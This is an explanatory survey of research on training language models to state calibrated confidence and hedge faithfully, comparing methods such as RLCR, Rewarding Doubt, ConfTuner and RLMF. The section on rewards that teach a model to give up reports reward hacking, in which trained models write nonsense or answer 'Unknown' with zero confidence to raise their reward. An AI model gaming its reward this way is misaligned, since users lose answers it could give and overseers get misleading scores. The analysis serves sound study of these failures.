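Damani and colleagues trained the base model Qwen2.5 7B on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, a test in which the model must combine facts from two passages. They removed one or both of the relevant passages from two-thirds of the questions, so that the model would often lack the information it needed. For each question, the model wrote its reasoning, an answer, an analysis of its uncertainty and a confidence score.

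After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model was right 63.0% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, so it must have stated nearly 100% confidence almost every time. With RLCR, the ECE was 0.03 and accuracy was 62.1%. On mathematics, the ECE fell from 0.26 to 0.10, again with almost no loss of accuracy.

Most of the improvement came from the reward, not the written analysis. Asking the ordinarily trained model to analyze its uncertainty only reduced its ECE to 0.34, whereas the RLCR model still had an ECE of 0.09 without the analysis. Skipping the analysis cut the RLCR model's average response from 249 tokens to 113. Damani and colleagues also compared RLCR with a separate model trained only to judge whether answers were right. This judge was slightly worse on HotpotQA, but on mathematics it had the same ECE and separated right answers from wrong ones better (AUROC of 0.78 against 0.67).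 Its drawback is that it requires running another large model.

*Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) trained Llama 3 8B to state its confidence in answers to trivia questions. The model answered first, then gave its confidence as a whole number from 0 to 10, and training treated the answer as fixed. With the number rescaled to a probability $c$, the reward was $\log c$ for a right answer and $\log(1-c)$ for a wrong one. This is cross-entropy with the sign reversed, a proper scoring rule, so the expected reward is highest when the model states the true probability that its answer is right. A wrong answer at full confidence would carry an infinite penalty, so the researchers capped it.

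The ECE fell from 0.346 to 0.023, and AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. Accuracy stayed at 63.1%, as expected when training doesn't change the answers. Gemma 2 9B and two sizes of Qwen2.5 also improved, but their ECE ended between 0.09 and 0.15. Training each model took seven days on one graphics processor.

Li, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *ConfTuner*, avoided reinforcement learning altogether. When a model is about to write its confidence, it assigns a probability $q_i$ to each whole percentage $i$ from 0 to 100. ConfTuner computes the squared error for every percentage and averages them with these probabilities:

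$$\text{loss}=\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i\left(z-\frac{i}{100}\right)^2.$$

Suppose the answer is wrong, and the model had a 70% chance of writing "90" and a 30% chance of writing "50". The loss is $0.7\times0.81+0.3\times0.25=0.642$. Over many questions, the loss is lowest when the model puts all its probability on the percentage closest to its true chance of being right. Training used 2,000 HotpotQA questions and took four minutes on four graphics processors.

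The table gives the ECE before and after each kind of training. For RLCR, "before" means the model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning. The unfamiliar questions come from test sets that the model did not train on, and their figures are averages except where the table names a subject.

| Training | Model | ECE on the trained kind of question | ECE on unfamiliar questions |
|---|---|---|---|
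| Damani and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 |
| Damani and colleagues, mathematics | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.26 → 0.10 | 0.49 → 0.25 |
| Bani-Harouni and colleagues, trivia | Llama 3 8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | Medicine: 0.45 → 0.11; common sense: 0.28 → 0.29 |
| Li and colleagues, HotpotQA | Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 |
| Li and colleagues, HotpotQA | Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 |
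| Li and colleagues, HotpotQA | Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 |

Calibration improved in every case on the kind of question used in training, but Qwen2.5 7B remained badly calibrated after ConfTuner. RLCR's figure of 0.03 isn't directly comparable with ConfTuner's results, because Damani and colleagues started from the base version of Qwen2.5 7B and used a modified HotpotQA, whereas ConfTuner started from the instruction-tuned version.

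### Rewards that teach a model to give up

Training that rewards only a proper scoring rule can make a model's answers worse. If the reward is the negative squared error of the stated confidence, a model that accurately states its probability $p$ of being right gets an expected reward of $-p(1-p)$, which is highest when $p$ is 0 or 1. A model with a 60% chance of being right gets −0.24 on average if it tries to answer correctly and states 60% confidence, but it can get 0 by writing nonsense and stating 0% confidence.

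Tan, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Reward Functions in Reinforcement Learning for Confidence Calibration*, show that in practice, rewarding only the stated confidence can make a model answer wrongly. They trained Qwen2.5 3B with different rewards. On the easiest mathematics problems in one set, the model was right 95.4% of the time after training on correctness alone, but less than 0.1% of the time after training on only the squared error or only the logarithmic score. Rewarding Doubt also uses the logarithmic score alone, but it avoids this failure because the model cannot change its answer to suit its confidence.

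Adding a reward for correctness solves the problem only if that reward is large enough. If the squared error counts $k$ times as much as in RLCR, an accurately calibrated model expects

$$p-kp(1-p)=p\,(1-k+kp).$$

For $k=2$ this is negative whenever $p$ is below one half, so the model does better by giving up on any question it would probably get wrong. Tan and colleagues tested that weighting on a version of HotpotQA with passages removed. Accuracy fell from 62.7% to 53.0% on the easiest questions and from 21.0% to 9.6% on the hardest, and the model sometimes answered "Unknown" with 0% confidence. Accuracy fell almost to zero on one set of mathematics problems but barely changed on another.

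A model trained this way withholds answers that it could have given with an accurate confidence of "40%". Some users might prefer "Unknown" to an answer with a 40% chance of being right, but a developer should choose the threshold for answering deliberately.

RLCR uses a weighting of $k=1$, the largest at which a model never earns a higher reward by giving up. In the same tests, this weighting gave an accuracy of 63.2% on the easiest HotpotQA questions and 20.3% on the hardest, close to the results of training on correctness alone.

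The work of Tan and colleagues also connects these rewards to Kalai and colleagues' marking scheme, in which a wrong answer costs $t/(1-t)$ points at a confidence threshold of $t$ and an abstention scores 0. Suppose a model states its confidence $c$ once, and a program then submits the answer at every threshold below $c$ and abstains at the rest. If the program averages the marks over all thresholds with weight $2(1-t)$, a right answer earns

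$$\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,dt = 1-(1-c)^2,$$

and a wrong answer earns

$$-\int_0^c 2(1-t)\,\frac{t}{1-t}\,dt=-c^2.$$

RLCR uses exactly these rewards, so it trains the model for every penalty at once, with more weight on the lower thresholds.

Some other weightings produce rewards that penalize overconfidence more heavily than underconfidence. In most of Tan and colleagues' tests, the models' errors shifted in the direction that the reward favored. But a reward that is sound in theory can still train a model badly. If all thresholds are weighted equally, a model never gains by giving up, yet training with this reward reduced accuracy on the easiest questions in one set of mathematics problems from 53.1% to 33.1%.

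### Does better calibration cost accuracy?

The derivation for RLCR shows that the best possible policy is both accurate and calibrated, but not that training will reach it. Training improves a model in small steps, and a step that improves accuracy can worsen calibration, or vice versa. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) argues that this happens in overconfident models.

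Suppose a model's right answers tend to have higher stated confidence than its wrong ones. A training step that improves accuracy makes right answers more likely, so it raises average confidence. A step that reduces overconfidence makes low-confidence responses more likely, and those are more often wrong. If a single reward applies to the whole response, improving accuracy and reducing overconfidence therefore conflict.

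To fix this, they give each part of the response its own reward. The reward for correctness changes only how the model writes its reasoning and answer, and the reward for calibration changes only how it states its confidence. They trained Qwen3 8B this way on mathematics problems and tested it on five problem sets, mostly from competitions.

| Training | Average accuracy | Average ECE |
|---|---|---|
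| None | 46.4% | 0.435 |
| Correctness only | 57.4% | 0.372 |
| RLCR | 56.5% | 0.139 |
| Separate rewards | 60.8% | 0.128 |

Separate rewards improved accuracy over RLCR by 4.3 points but made little difference to the ECE. The evidence that RLCR harms accuracy is weaker than Ma and colleagues suggest. They emphasize a fall from 40.0% to 32.8% on the 2024 AIME, an American mathematics competition, but that test has only 30 problems, so the gap is about two problems. RLCR also did worse on the 2025 AIME, but it did better than correctness-only training on the other three sets when both models had to state their confidence. A later comparison on eight sets of mathematics problems, also with Qwen3 8B, showed no loss, with accuracy of 65.3% for RLCR and 64.2% for correctness-only training.

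The separate-reward method has its own flaw. It scores confidence by absolute error, which, as Tan and colleagues point out, is not a proper scoring rule. The target is a mixture of whether this answer was right and how often the model's attempts at the question were right. Suppose the two count equally, the model is right 60% of the time, and it can't distinguish its right answers from its wrong ones. The target is then 80% after a right answer and 30% after a wrong one. The average absolute error is lowest if the model always states 80%, which is 20 points too high. The average squared error is lowest at 60%, which matches the model's accuracy. Ma and colleagues still measured a good ECE, so the flaw matters less in practice than in theory, at least on their tests, but a developer could remove it by using squared error.

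### A handful of numbers

Many models still state only a few different confidence levels after training on a calibration reward. Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, trace this to tendencies the models had before this training. They sampled ten responses per question from Qwen3 8B, Gemma 4 E2B and OLMo 3 7B. Fewer than 5% of the responses stated a confidence below 50%, and stated confidence was similarly high for right and wrong answers.

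Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model tries. If a model states a value with probability $\pi_i$, the strength of the push towards or away from that value is

$$\pi_i\,(u_i-\bar u),$$

where $u_i$ is the expected reward for stating it and $\bar u$ is the model's current average reward. Take a question that the model gets right half the time. Under the squared error, stating 50% earns −0.25 on average and stating 95% earns about −0.45. If the model states 95% on 99 occasions out of 100 and 50% on the other one, the push towards 50% is 0.002. If it already used the two numbers equally often, the push would be 0.051, about 25 times as strong. The better number gets little reinforcement because the model hardly ever states it.

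When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3 8B with RLCR, its ECE fell during training but its AUROC did not rise. Its stated confidence had mainly shifted between a few dominant values. The model's accuracy was 39.1% lower on a hard set of mathematics problems than on an easier one, but its average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

They propose an extra stage of training on examples before reinforcement learning begins. The model answers each question 50 times, and each response gets a confidence target halfway between the model's success rate on the question and the result of that response. They then pick the same number of examples for each target, so the training covers the whole range of confidence. The model learns to state its confidence from all the examples, but learns reasoning only from those with right answers. This keeps the low-confidence examples that Cacioli's first attempt had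 lost, without teaching the model to imitate mistakes.

The extra stage improved all five reinforcement learning methods that Wang and colleagues tried. For RLCR, ECE on mathematics fell from 0.145 to 0.086 and AUROC rose from 0.82 to 0.86. Accuracy also rose slightly.

Fan, Gao and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Verbalized Confidence*, attribute the problem to writing the confidence as text. If the right number is 70%, a model that sometimes states 60% and sometimes 80% has an average squared error 0.01 higher than one that always states 70%. Training therefore pushes the model to settle on one number for each question. It could still use different numbers for different questions, but in practice the numbers cluster. They measured this with the effective count of values, $1/\sum_v p_v^2$, where $p_v$ is the share of answers with the value $v$. A model that used ten values equally often would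 have an effective count of 10. One that stated 95% on nine answers out of ten, and split the rest equally between two other values, would have an effective count of 1.2. The effective count was below 10 after ordinary reinforcement learning, after RLCR and after training with separate rewards. Ma and colleagues had described the confidence from separate rewards as balanced and continuous, so the two studies disagree about that method.

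Fan and colleagues address this by reserving two tokens, one for high confidence and one for low, and taking their relative probability as the model's confidence. This value can be anything between 0 and 1, and training can adjust it directly, without the model first having to sample a better number. They report that this method had the best accuracy and calibration of those they compared, in both mathematics and programming. However, the model no longer writes the number, so a developer would have to display it beside the answer. Wang and colleagues got a wider spread of confidence values while keeping them as text, so writing the number out can't be the only cause of the clustering.

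Stating only a few different confidence values isn't necessarily bad for users, who may not care about the difference between 71% and 74%. It becomes a problem when right and wrong answers get the same value. *LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) trained a Qwen model and a Llama model the same way, with a reward of $2cz-c^2$, which is equivalent to RLCR's. It reports that the Qwen model reached a very low ECE while stating mostly low confidence, whereas the Llama model used a broader range. As with the assistant that always states 72%, the low ECE doesn't show that the Qwen model's confidence would help anyone choose which answers to check.

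### Unfamiliar questions

Calibration training transfers only in part to questions unlike those in the training set. After RLCR, Damani and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.21 to 0.25 on unfamiliar questions. Wang and colleagues, who trained on mathematics and tested on reading comprehension, factual questions and other kinds of reasoning, measured 0.312 with RLCR and 0.182 after adding their extra stage. These figures are much better than the 0.46 to 0.52 measured for the same models after training on correctness alone, but an ECE of 0.2 still means that stated confidence differs from accuracy by 20 percentage points on average.

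One likely reason is that much of what a model learns in this training is its average accuracy on the training questions. Damani and colleagues' model had a Brier score of 0.37 on HotpotQA after ordinary training and 0.21 after RLCR. Its accuracy was 62.1%, so it could have scored 0.235 by stating 62.1% every time. More than four-fifths of the improvement could therefore have come from learning a single average, which would be wrong for easier or harder questions. GPT-3's underconfidence on the easier problems in the study by Lin and colleagues fits this explanation.

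But the training can teach more than an average. After Rewarding Doubt, Llama 3 8B's stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones better, even on subjects not used in the training. Its AUROC rose from 0.51 to 0.66 on medical exam questions and from 0.54 to 0.64 on common-sense questions. ECE did not improve on the common-sense questions, so the model ranked its answers better but still stated the wrong level of confidence. A developer could correct the level with a sample of marked answers from the new subject, but for a general assistant there is no way to determine in advance which correction each subject needs.

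Training a model on more examples of the desired behavior can also damage its other abilities. Damani and colleagues tried a version of RLCR for mathematics that began with training on 500 examples of how to analyze uncertainty. On unfamiliar questions, this version had the best ECE, 0.18, but its accuracy was 43.8%, compared with 50.9% for RLCR without the examples. They suspect that the examples made the model forget some of what it knew.

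Models trained with RLCR also gave inconsistent confidences across different answers to the same question. If a question has only one right answer, the confidences for its different answers should add up to no more than 100%. When Damani and colleagues sampled several answers to such questions, the totals were close to that limit on HotpotQA but exceeded it on unfamiliar questions, though by less than after ordinary training.

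A wider mix of training questions might help, as it did for probes trained on more than 40 datasets. But all of these methods need a person or program to mark each answer right or wrong, and marking mistakes carry over into the confidence. Tan and colleagues cite an extension that scores each sentence of a longer answer, but their own analysis assumes one answer that is completely right or completely wrong, so it doesn't cover most open-ended requests.

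### Larger models and released assistants

*CALIBER* (Finlay, Kurien and colleagues, 2026) trains the largest model in these reinforcement learning experiments, with 30 billion parameters. The work comes from Cohere Labs, the research arm of the developer Cohere. The model states its confidence twice, because it has different information before and after it reasons. Before reasoning, it estimates how likely it is to solve the question, and training compares this number with its success rate over several attempts. After reasoning, it estimates how likely its answer is to be right, and training compares that number with whether that particular answer is correct.

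On mathematics, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way had an ECE 52.5% lower than the best method that asked for confidence once. Its accuracy was within 2.1 points of the best. The 30-billion-parameter model also had the lowest ECE of the methods compared, but it did not clearly lead on the Brier score or AUROC. This suggests that calibration rewards keep working as models grow, though commercial assistants are probably much larger.

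None of these papers describes a released assistant trained with a calibration reward. Some developers are interested in the method, since several researchers on Fan and colleagues' paper work at the Alibaba unit that makes the Qwen models. Companies don't publish every detail of their training, so one of them may already use such a reward.

Outsiders can get better-calibrated confidence for a closed assistant's answers by training another model to rate them. Li and colleagues used ConfTuner to train Llama 3.1 8B to rate how likely GPT-4o's answers were to be correct. Across five sets of questions, the average ECE was 0.097 for Llama's ratings and 0.164 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The ratings helped most on questions about common misconceptions, where the ECE fell from 0.313 to 0.156, and hardly at all on school mathematics, where GPT-4o was already well calibrated.

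## Can hedging in ordinary words be made to match the model's uncertainty?

Small models can learn to express confidence that roughly matches their intrinsic confidence, but the best method so far needs a second model to turn that confidence into hedges. Large commercial assistants hedge less faithfully, even with prompts designed to help. Hedges matter because most people never ask an assistant for a percentage. However, a hedge can match the model's intrinsic confidence even when the answer is false.

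### Scoring a hedge

Yona and colleagues began this line of work in 2024 with a faithfulness formula that compares how decisive each claim sounds with the model's intrinsic confidence in it. A judge model, Google's Gemini Ultra, rates the decisiveness. To estimate the confidence, it counts how many of 20 further answers from the model contradict the first. Counting contradictions avoids penalizing a model that sometimes says "Hawaii" and sometimes "Honolulu, Hawaii", since the two answers are compatible.

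A simple average of these scores would overrate a model that never hedges. Its decisiveness is always 1, so its average faithfulness equals its average intrinsic confidence, which may be high. Yona and colleagues therefore use conditional mean faithful generation (cMFG). They sort the answers into ten bins by intrinsic confidence, average the faithfulness within each bin, and average the ten results with equal weight. Low-confidence answers then count as much as high-confidence ones, even if they are rarer.

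A model that always sounds certain scores 0.5 on cMFG, and Yona and colleagues treat 0.5 as the baseline for hedging that has no relation to confidence. But the formula is more generous to moderate wording. If every answer has the same decisiveness $d$, and intrinsic confidence $v$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, the score is

$$1-\int_0^1 |d-v|\,dv = 1-\frac{d^2+(1-d)^2}{2}.$$

This gives 0.5 at $d=1$ but 0.75 at $d=0.5$. A model that attached "maybe" to every answer could therefore score 0.75 without helping anyone choose which answers to check.

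Yona and colleagues tested five GPT and Gemini models on factual questions and scored how well their hedging matched their uncertainty. With an ordinary prompt, the models never hedged and scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Telling Gemini Ultra to hedge when unsure raised its score to 0.70 on PopQA, a set of questions about mostly obscure people and works, but adding four worked examples to the prompt lowered it to 0.53. Even when told to hedge, the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones as fact.

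cMFG also has trouble with models whose intrinsic confidence covers only part of the scale. Suppose a model's confidence always lies between 0.6 and 1, and its hedges match it perfectly. Six of the ten bins are empty, and if the researcher fills them with the baseline of 0.5, the model scores only 0.7. Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, propose a revision called cMFG*. Each bin holds the same number of answers and counts in proportion to $w_j$, the width of the confidence range it covers. If $f_j$ is the average faithfulness in bin $j$, then

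$$\mathrm{cMFG}^{*}=\frac{\sum_j w_j f_j}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

The model in the example now scores 1. The choice of score can change which model ranks higher. Gemini 3.1 Pro is behind Gemini 3 Flash on cMFG (0.54 against 0.59) but ahead of it on cMFG* (0.70 against 0.66). A weakness of the revision is that a narrow range of confidence also raises the score for constant hedging. If confidence is spread evenly between 0.6 and 1, a model whose every answer sounds 80% certain scores 0.9.

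All these scores depend on how the judge reads the hedges. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues compared judges' ratings of 300 hedged answers with human ratings. The method from Yona and colleagues correlated at only 0.21 with the human ratings, while a new prompt and judge reached 0.67. Small differences between scores from different studies therefore mean little.

### Does each hedge have a stable meaning?

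A model might use hedges differently from people but still consistently. If it wrote "perhaps" only when its confidence was around 90%, a developer could translate the word into that number. Liu and Cohan tested this with 13 models on 11 datasets. For each model and dataset, they defined a hedge's meaning as the model's average intrinsic confidence over all the sentences that contained the hedge.

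Each hedge's usual meaning applied fairly well to new questions from the same dataset, where a sentence's intrinsic confidence differed from that meaning by 0.08 to 0.16 on average, depending on the model. When Liu and Cohan applied the meanings from one dataset to another, the difference grew to between 0.12 and 0.29. For GPT-5, it rose from 0.11 to 0.26. This is partly because the same hedge tends to go with higher confidence on datasets where the model is more accurate. A developer who worked out what "probably" means on trivia questions could not rely on that figure for medical questions.

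The hedges' meanings also cluster together. Within a dataset, their standard deviation was only 8% to 29% of their mean. GPT-5's figure was 16%, so if its hedges had an average meaning of 0.8, most would lie between about 0.67 and 0.93. The models' intrinsic confidence generally ranged from 0 to 1, so the clustering does not come from a lack of doubtful answers. However, larger models showed several distinct groups of hedges within the narrow range, which suggests that they distinguish a few levels of confidence.

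In most of the 13 models that Liu and Cohan tested, the presence of a hedge indicates something about confidence, but the choice between "probably" and "possibly" indicates much less. When they counted the absence of a hedge as one more hedge, models seemed to rank their hedges consistently, and the average rank correlation between datasets was 0.68 or more in 11 models. When they excluded unhedged sentences, the correlation fell from 0.88 to 0.27 for Qwen3-32B and from 0.86 to 0.39 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Qwen3-1.7B was an exception and stayed at about 0.78.

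Liu and Cohan asked for short answers with at most one hedge per sentence. In longer answers, a model can also express doubt by giving alternatives or explaining what it could not establish, and their measure would miss this.

### Hedges against human ratings and known probabilities

Tao, Yeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Language Models Express Uncertainty Like Human?*, took a more favorable view of hedging. They had four commercial models write answers at five levels of confidence, then paid people to rate the confidence expressed in 10,000 of them from 0 to 100, with five ratings per answer. A small model trained to predict these ratings had a mean squared error of 51, or a typical error of about 7 points, compared with 278, or about 17 points, for GPT-5 using the judging method from Yona and colleagues.

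The comparison favors the small model, because it was trained on ratings collected in the same survey. Tao and colleagues also kept only the ratings close to the average for the intended level of confidence, about a quarter of the 50,000 they collected, so the data leave out most of the disagreement among readers about what a hedge means.

Tao and colleagues used this tool to turn hedges into numbers and compare them with whether the answers were right. The table shows the results for GPT-5 mini on SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, and on PopQA. ECE leaves out abstentions, while AUROC counts them as zero confidence.

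| Source of confidence | ECE, SimpleQA | AUROC, SimpleQA | ECE, PopQA | AUROC, PopQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedges, ordinary prompt | 0.484 | 0.759 | 0.292 | 0.567 |
| Hedges, told to hedge when unsure | 0.342 | 0.808 | 0.231 | 0.665 |
| Stated number | 0.289 | 0.808 | 0.327 | 0.791 |
| Repeated sampling | 0.260 | 0.726 | 0.112 | 0.808 |

The instruction to hedge helped on every measure. Tao and colleagues conclude that careful prompting makes hedges competitive with other methods, which is partly true. On PopQA, the hedges had a lower ECE than the stated numbers but were worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. An ECE of 0.23 or 0.34 is still poor. The open model gpt-oss-120b barely benefited from the instruction on SimpleQA, where its hedges had an ECE of 0.630 and an AUROC of 0.562.

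Yona and colleagues had found that prompting did little, and Tao and colleagues present their own result as a disagreement. Both findings can be true, because one study compared hedges with correctness and the other compared them with sampling consistency.

When a hedge fails to match a model's confidence, the model may lack a usable estimate of that confidence, or it may be bad at putting probabilities into words. *Consistent but Miscalibrated* (Cerda-Mardini, Chandar and Madathil, 2026) isolated the second problem by giving models the probabilities. Nine models each received 100 risk estimates, such as the chance of a flood. For each estimate, the model chose one of seven phrases for the likelihood, from "exceptionally unlikely" to "virtually certain", and one of seven for how uncertain the estimate was. The score, from 0 to 1, measures whether stronger phrases go with higher values and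 penalizes a model that leaves some phrases unused.

GPT-5.4 scored 0.96 on likelihood and always chose the same phrase for the same input. Its phrases also matched the ranges that experts assign to them, with an average error of 0.08. The next best models, Qwen3-32B and Qwen3-4B, scored 0.78 and 0.70 on likelihood, and the rest did worse. On uncertainty, no model scored above 0.40, and GPT-5.4 scored 0.37. The models did no better when they were given summary figures than when they had to work these out from the 100 estimates, so Cerda-Mardini and colleagues think the problem lies in turning numbers into words.

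The poor uncertainty result partly reflects how it was scored. The widest set of estimates had a standard deviation of only about 7 percentage points, and the narrowest less than 1. It would be reasonable not to call any of these "completely uncertain", but the score penalizes a model for not using the phrase. When the researchers scored the same choices against the variance of the estimates, GPT-5.4's score rose to 0.57.

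The likelihood result matters more for hedging, because hedges mostly express how likely an answer is to be right. GPT-5.4 can put a known probability into words almost perfectly, at least when it chooses from a list. If it hedges badly in conversation, its main difficulty is probably estimating or using its own confidence. Small models also have trouble with the wording, which is a reason to let another model choose the words.

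### Prompts and training examples

The easiest remedy is a better prompt. In *MetaFaith*, Liu and colleagues had one model write system prompts for another, drawing on the psychology of metacognition, the ability to monitor and regulate one's own thinking. A typical prompt describes the model as highly aware of its own confidence and instructs it to hedge precisely when it is unsure. The method requires no training and works on closed models. Across 14 models and 10 datasets, it improved faithfulness by up to 61%, and 83% of the time human judges preferred its results to those of a simple request to hedge.

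The prompts make models hedge more like people, but they don't make the choice of words more informative. When Liu and Cohan used a prompt of this kind on four models, the hedges became more similar in meaning in all four. For Llama 3.1 8B, the spread of those meanings fell from 29% of the mean to 13%.

A developer can instead train the model on faithful examples, as Eikema, Ilia and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty*, did with a method called Faithful Uncertainty Tuning. They built each example in five steps:

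1. Sample an answer from the model.
2. Split it into separate claims.
3. Estimate the model's confidence in each claim by checking how many of its other sampled answers contradict it.
4. Attach a hedge from a fixed table based on studies of how people read such phrases. Confidence from 0.55 to 0.70 becomes "likely", for example, and from 0.80 to 0.90 "very likely".
5. Join the hedged claims into a new answer.

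The model then learns from these examples by ordinary fine-tuning. This doesn't require knowing the correct answers, because the hedges depend only on how consistent the model's answers are across samples. The training is also meant to leave the answers unchanged. If the model names one director in 60% of its samples and another in 40%, it should keep naming them that often but add a suitable hedge to each.

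Eikema and colleagues trained three open models with 7 to 13 billion parameters on ten samples for each of 5,654 PopQA questions. When the hedges were part of the sentence, training raised the models' cMFG, a measure of how well hedging matches a model's uncertainty, from 0.52–0.53 to 0.71–0.79. Adding a separate phrase at the end, such as "It is likely", raised it less, to 0.59–0.73. The largest model did almost as well on two other sets of factual questions, and its accuracy fell by 0.5 to 3.6 percentage points. Preparing the examples took 15 hours, and training each model took about two and a half.

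These scores are close to the 0.75 that a constant "maybe" could get, but the trained model did vary its hedges. It called Woody Allen "very likely" to be the director of one film and Bryan Elsley "unlikely" to be the director of another. The second answer matches the model's confidence, but it is odd to give a user who asked for a name one that is probably wrong by the model's own estimate. For confidence below 0.1, the table's term is "impossible", which turns a weak guess into a firm denial. "I don't know" would be clearer in such cases.

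### Reinforcement learning with self-judgment

The most successful method so far is reinforcement learning with metacognitive feedback (RLMF), which Liu and colleagues published in June 2026. The model first learns to follow every sentence with a confidence number that matches its uncertainty. Another model then turns the numbers into hedges.

During training, the model writes 32 responses to each question. Its intrinsic confidence $g_i$ in a sentence depends on how well that sentence agrees with other sampled responses. If it stated the confidence $c_i$ for that sentence, a response with $n$ sentences earns the faithfulness reward

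$$r_{\text{faith}}=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl[1-(c_i-g_i)^2\bigr].$$

This resembles Damani and colleagues' calibration reward, but with the model's own consistency in place of the correct answer. The full reward gives faithfulness a weight of 12, and correctness and factual calibration a weight of 1 each. Factual calibration uses the squared gap between average stated confidence and correctness. Two terms with a weight of 3 each keep the output in the required format.

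The self-judgment step comes next. The model sees its own response and estimates, from 0 to 1, how well the confidence it stated matches its true confidence. The researchers compare this estimate, $F_{\text{pred}}$, with $F_{\text{gold}}$, the share of sentences in which the stated number was within 0.10 of intrinsic confidence. The quality of the self-judgment is

$$Z=1-(F_{\text{pred}}-F_{\text{gold}})^2.$$

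Reinforcement learning of this kind strengthens responses that score above the average for their question. If a response has above-average faithfulness, RLMF multiplies the faithfulness part of that strengthening by $1+Z$. Suppose every number in a response is faithful, so $F_{\text{gold}}=1$. The multiplier is 1.99 if the model estimated its faithfulness at 0.9, but 1.36 if it estimated 0.2. Training therefore favors faithful responses that the model also rates as faithful.

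The researchers also use the model's self-judgments to help choose the training questions. Before training, the model answers PopQA questions with hedges and rates how well its wording matches its confidence. The researchers use the 1,000 questions with the highest ratings and the 1,000 with the lowest.

Finally, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite rewrites the response. For each sentence, it receives a description of the desired style and 20 hedges that people had rated close to the stated number. It must add suitable hedges without changing any facts. A developer can adjust the style for doctors or schoolchildren without retraining the model.

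The table compares the methods on ten datasets. The two rows for reinforcement learning without rewriting measure stated numbers, and the others measure hedges.

| Method | cMFG*, Llama 3.1 8B | Accuracy | cMFG*, Qwen3-8B | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.60 | 31% | 0.54 | 55% |
| MetaFaith prompt | 0.67 | 28% | 0.63 | 51% |
| Faithful Uncertainty Tuning | 0.66 | 31% | 0.67 | 38% |
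| Reinforcement learning without self-judgment | 0.77 | 40% | 0.51 | 59% |
| RLMF, stated numbers | 0.84 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |
| RLMF, rewritten as hedges | 0.82 | 41% | 0.83 | 57% |

With a MetaFaith prompt, GPT-5 scored 0.61 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.70, so two small models hedge more faithfully than these much larger ones. The researchers turned off or minimized reasoning in the large models, and stronger assistants have come out since, so today's assistants may do better in normal use.

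RLMF also scores above the 0.75 that a model could get by always hedging to the same degree. Always saying "maybe" would be very faithful for answers with middling confidence but would score only about 0.55 at either end of the scale, whereas Liu and colleagues report similar faithfulness at every level. People preferred the rewritten answers to those from Faithful Uncertainty Tuning in at least 95% of comparisons for variety, naturalness, helpfulness and suitability to the context.

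### Does RLMF generalize?

Liu and colleagues stress that reinforcement learning on PopQA alone improved faithfulness on nine other datasets, including mathematics. But they had already fine-tuned each model on 1,800 examples drawn from all ten datasets, with the model's intrinsic confidence attached to each sentence. This fine-tuning was meant to teach the output format, but the examples also showed each model how its confidence varied across kinds of question. Without this stage, Qwen3-8B's average faithfulness score was about 0.69 instead of 0.83, while Llama 3.1 8B's fell much less.

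The benefit of self-judgment is also hard to interpret. Without it, Qwen3-8B ended up slightly less faithful than before training, so the improvement to 0.83 looks large. But the researchers noticed that ordinary reinforcement learning often left models writing garbled text after their answers, and that RLMF mostly prevented this. Some of the gain may come from more stable training rather than better self-knowledge. In Llama 3.1 8B, which did well without self-judgment, adding it raised the score by 0.07.

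Choices that seem minor had large effects. Tightening the tolerance for a faithful number from 0.10 to 0.05 lowered Llama's score from 0.84 to 0.74, and replacing the squared gap in $Z$ with the plain difference lowered it from 0.84 to 0.77. The researchers compared many such variants on the same ten datasets and kept the best, so the published score is probably a little higher than a developer would get on new questions.

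None of the trained models has more than 8 billion parameters. A larger model might learn the task more easily, since GPT-5.4 already handles probability words well. But nobody has published a test of RLMF on a model the size of a commercial assistant.

RLMF does not teach an assistant to hedge as it writes, because another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, adds the hedges after the answer is finished. This adds a second model call to every reply. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite also judged how decisive the rewritten sentences sounded, and its ratings may agree with its own word choices more than a human reader's would. This possible bias does not affect the scores for stated numbers.

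### When faithful and factual calibration conflict

A faithful hedge tells the user how consistently the model gives an answer. Suppose a model repeats a claim in 90% of its samples, but claims of this kind are right only half the time. A faithful model would say "very likely", while a factually calibrated one would say "it could go either way". If $g$ is intrinsic confidence, $q$ the chance of being right and $c$ the confidence that the model expresses, then

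$$|c-g|+|c-q|\ge |g-q|.$$

In this example, the two gaps add up to at least 0.4, whatever the wording. If intrinsic confidence were accurate, $g$ would equal $q$ and the conflict would disappear.

The weights in RLMF settle the conflict in favor of faithfulness. Leaving aside the self-judgment step, the reward for a one-sentence answer is highest when

$$c=\frac{12g+q}{13}.$$

With $g=0.9$ and $q=0.5$, the best number to state is 87%, so the training teaches the model to sound confident about a claim that has only a 50% chance of being true.

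Yona and colleagues give two arguments for making faithfulness the goal. The first is that factual calibration is too demanding. A model that can't distinguish its true claims from its false ones can be calibrated only by hedging them all equally, which doesn't help the user decide which to doubt. The second is about honesty. They imagine a model that has learned falsehoods from conspiracy forums and is confident in them. Hedging those claims with "I'm really not sure" would misrepresent the model's confidence.

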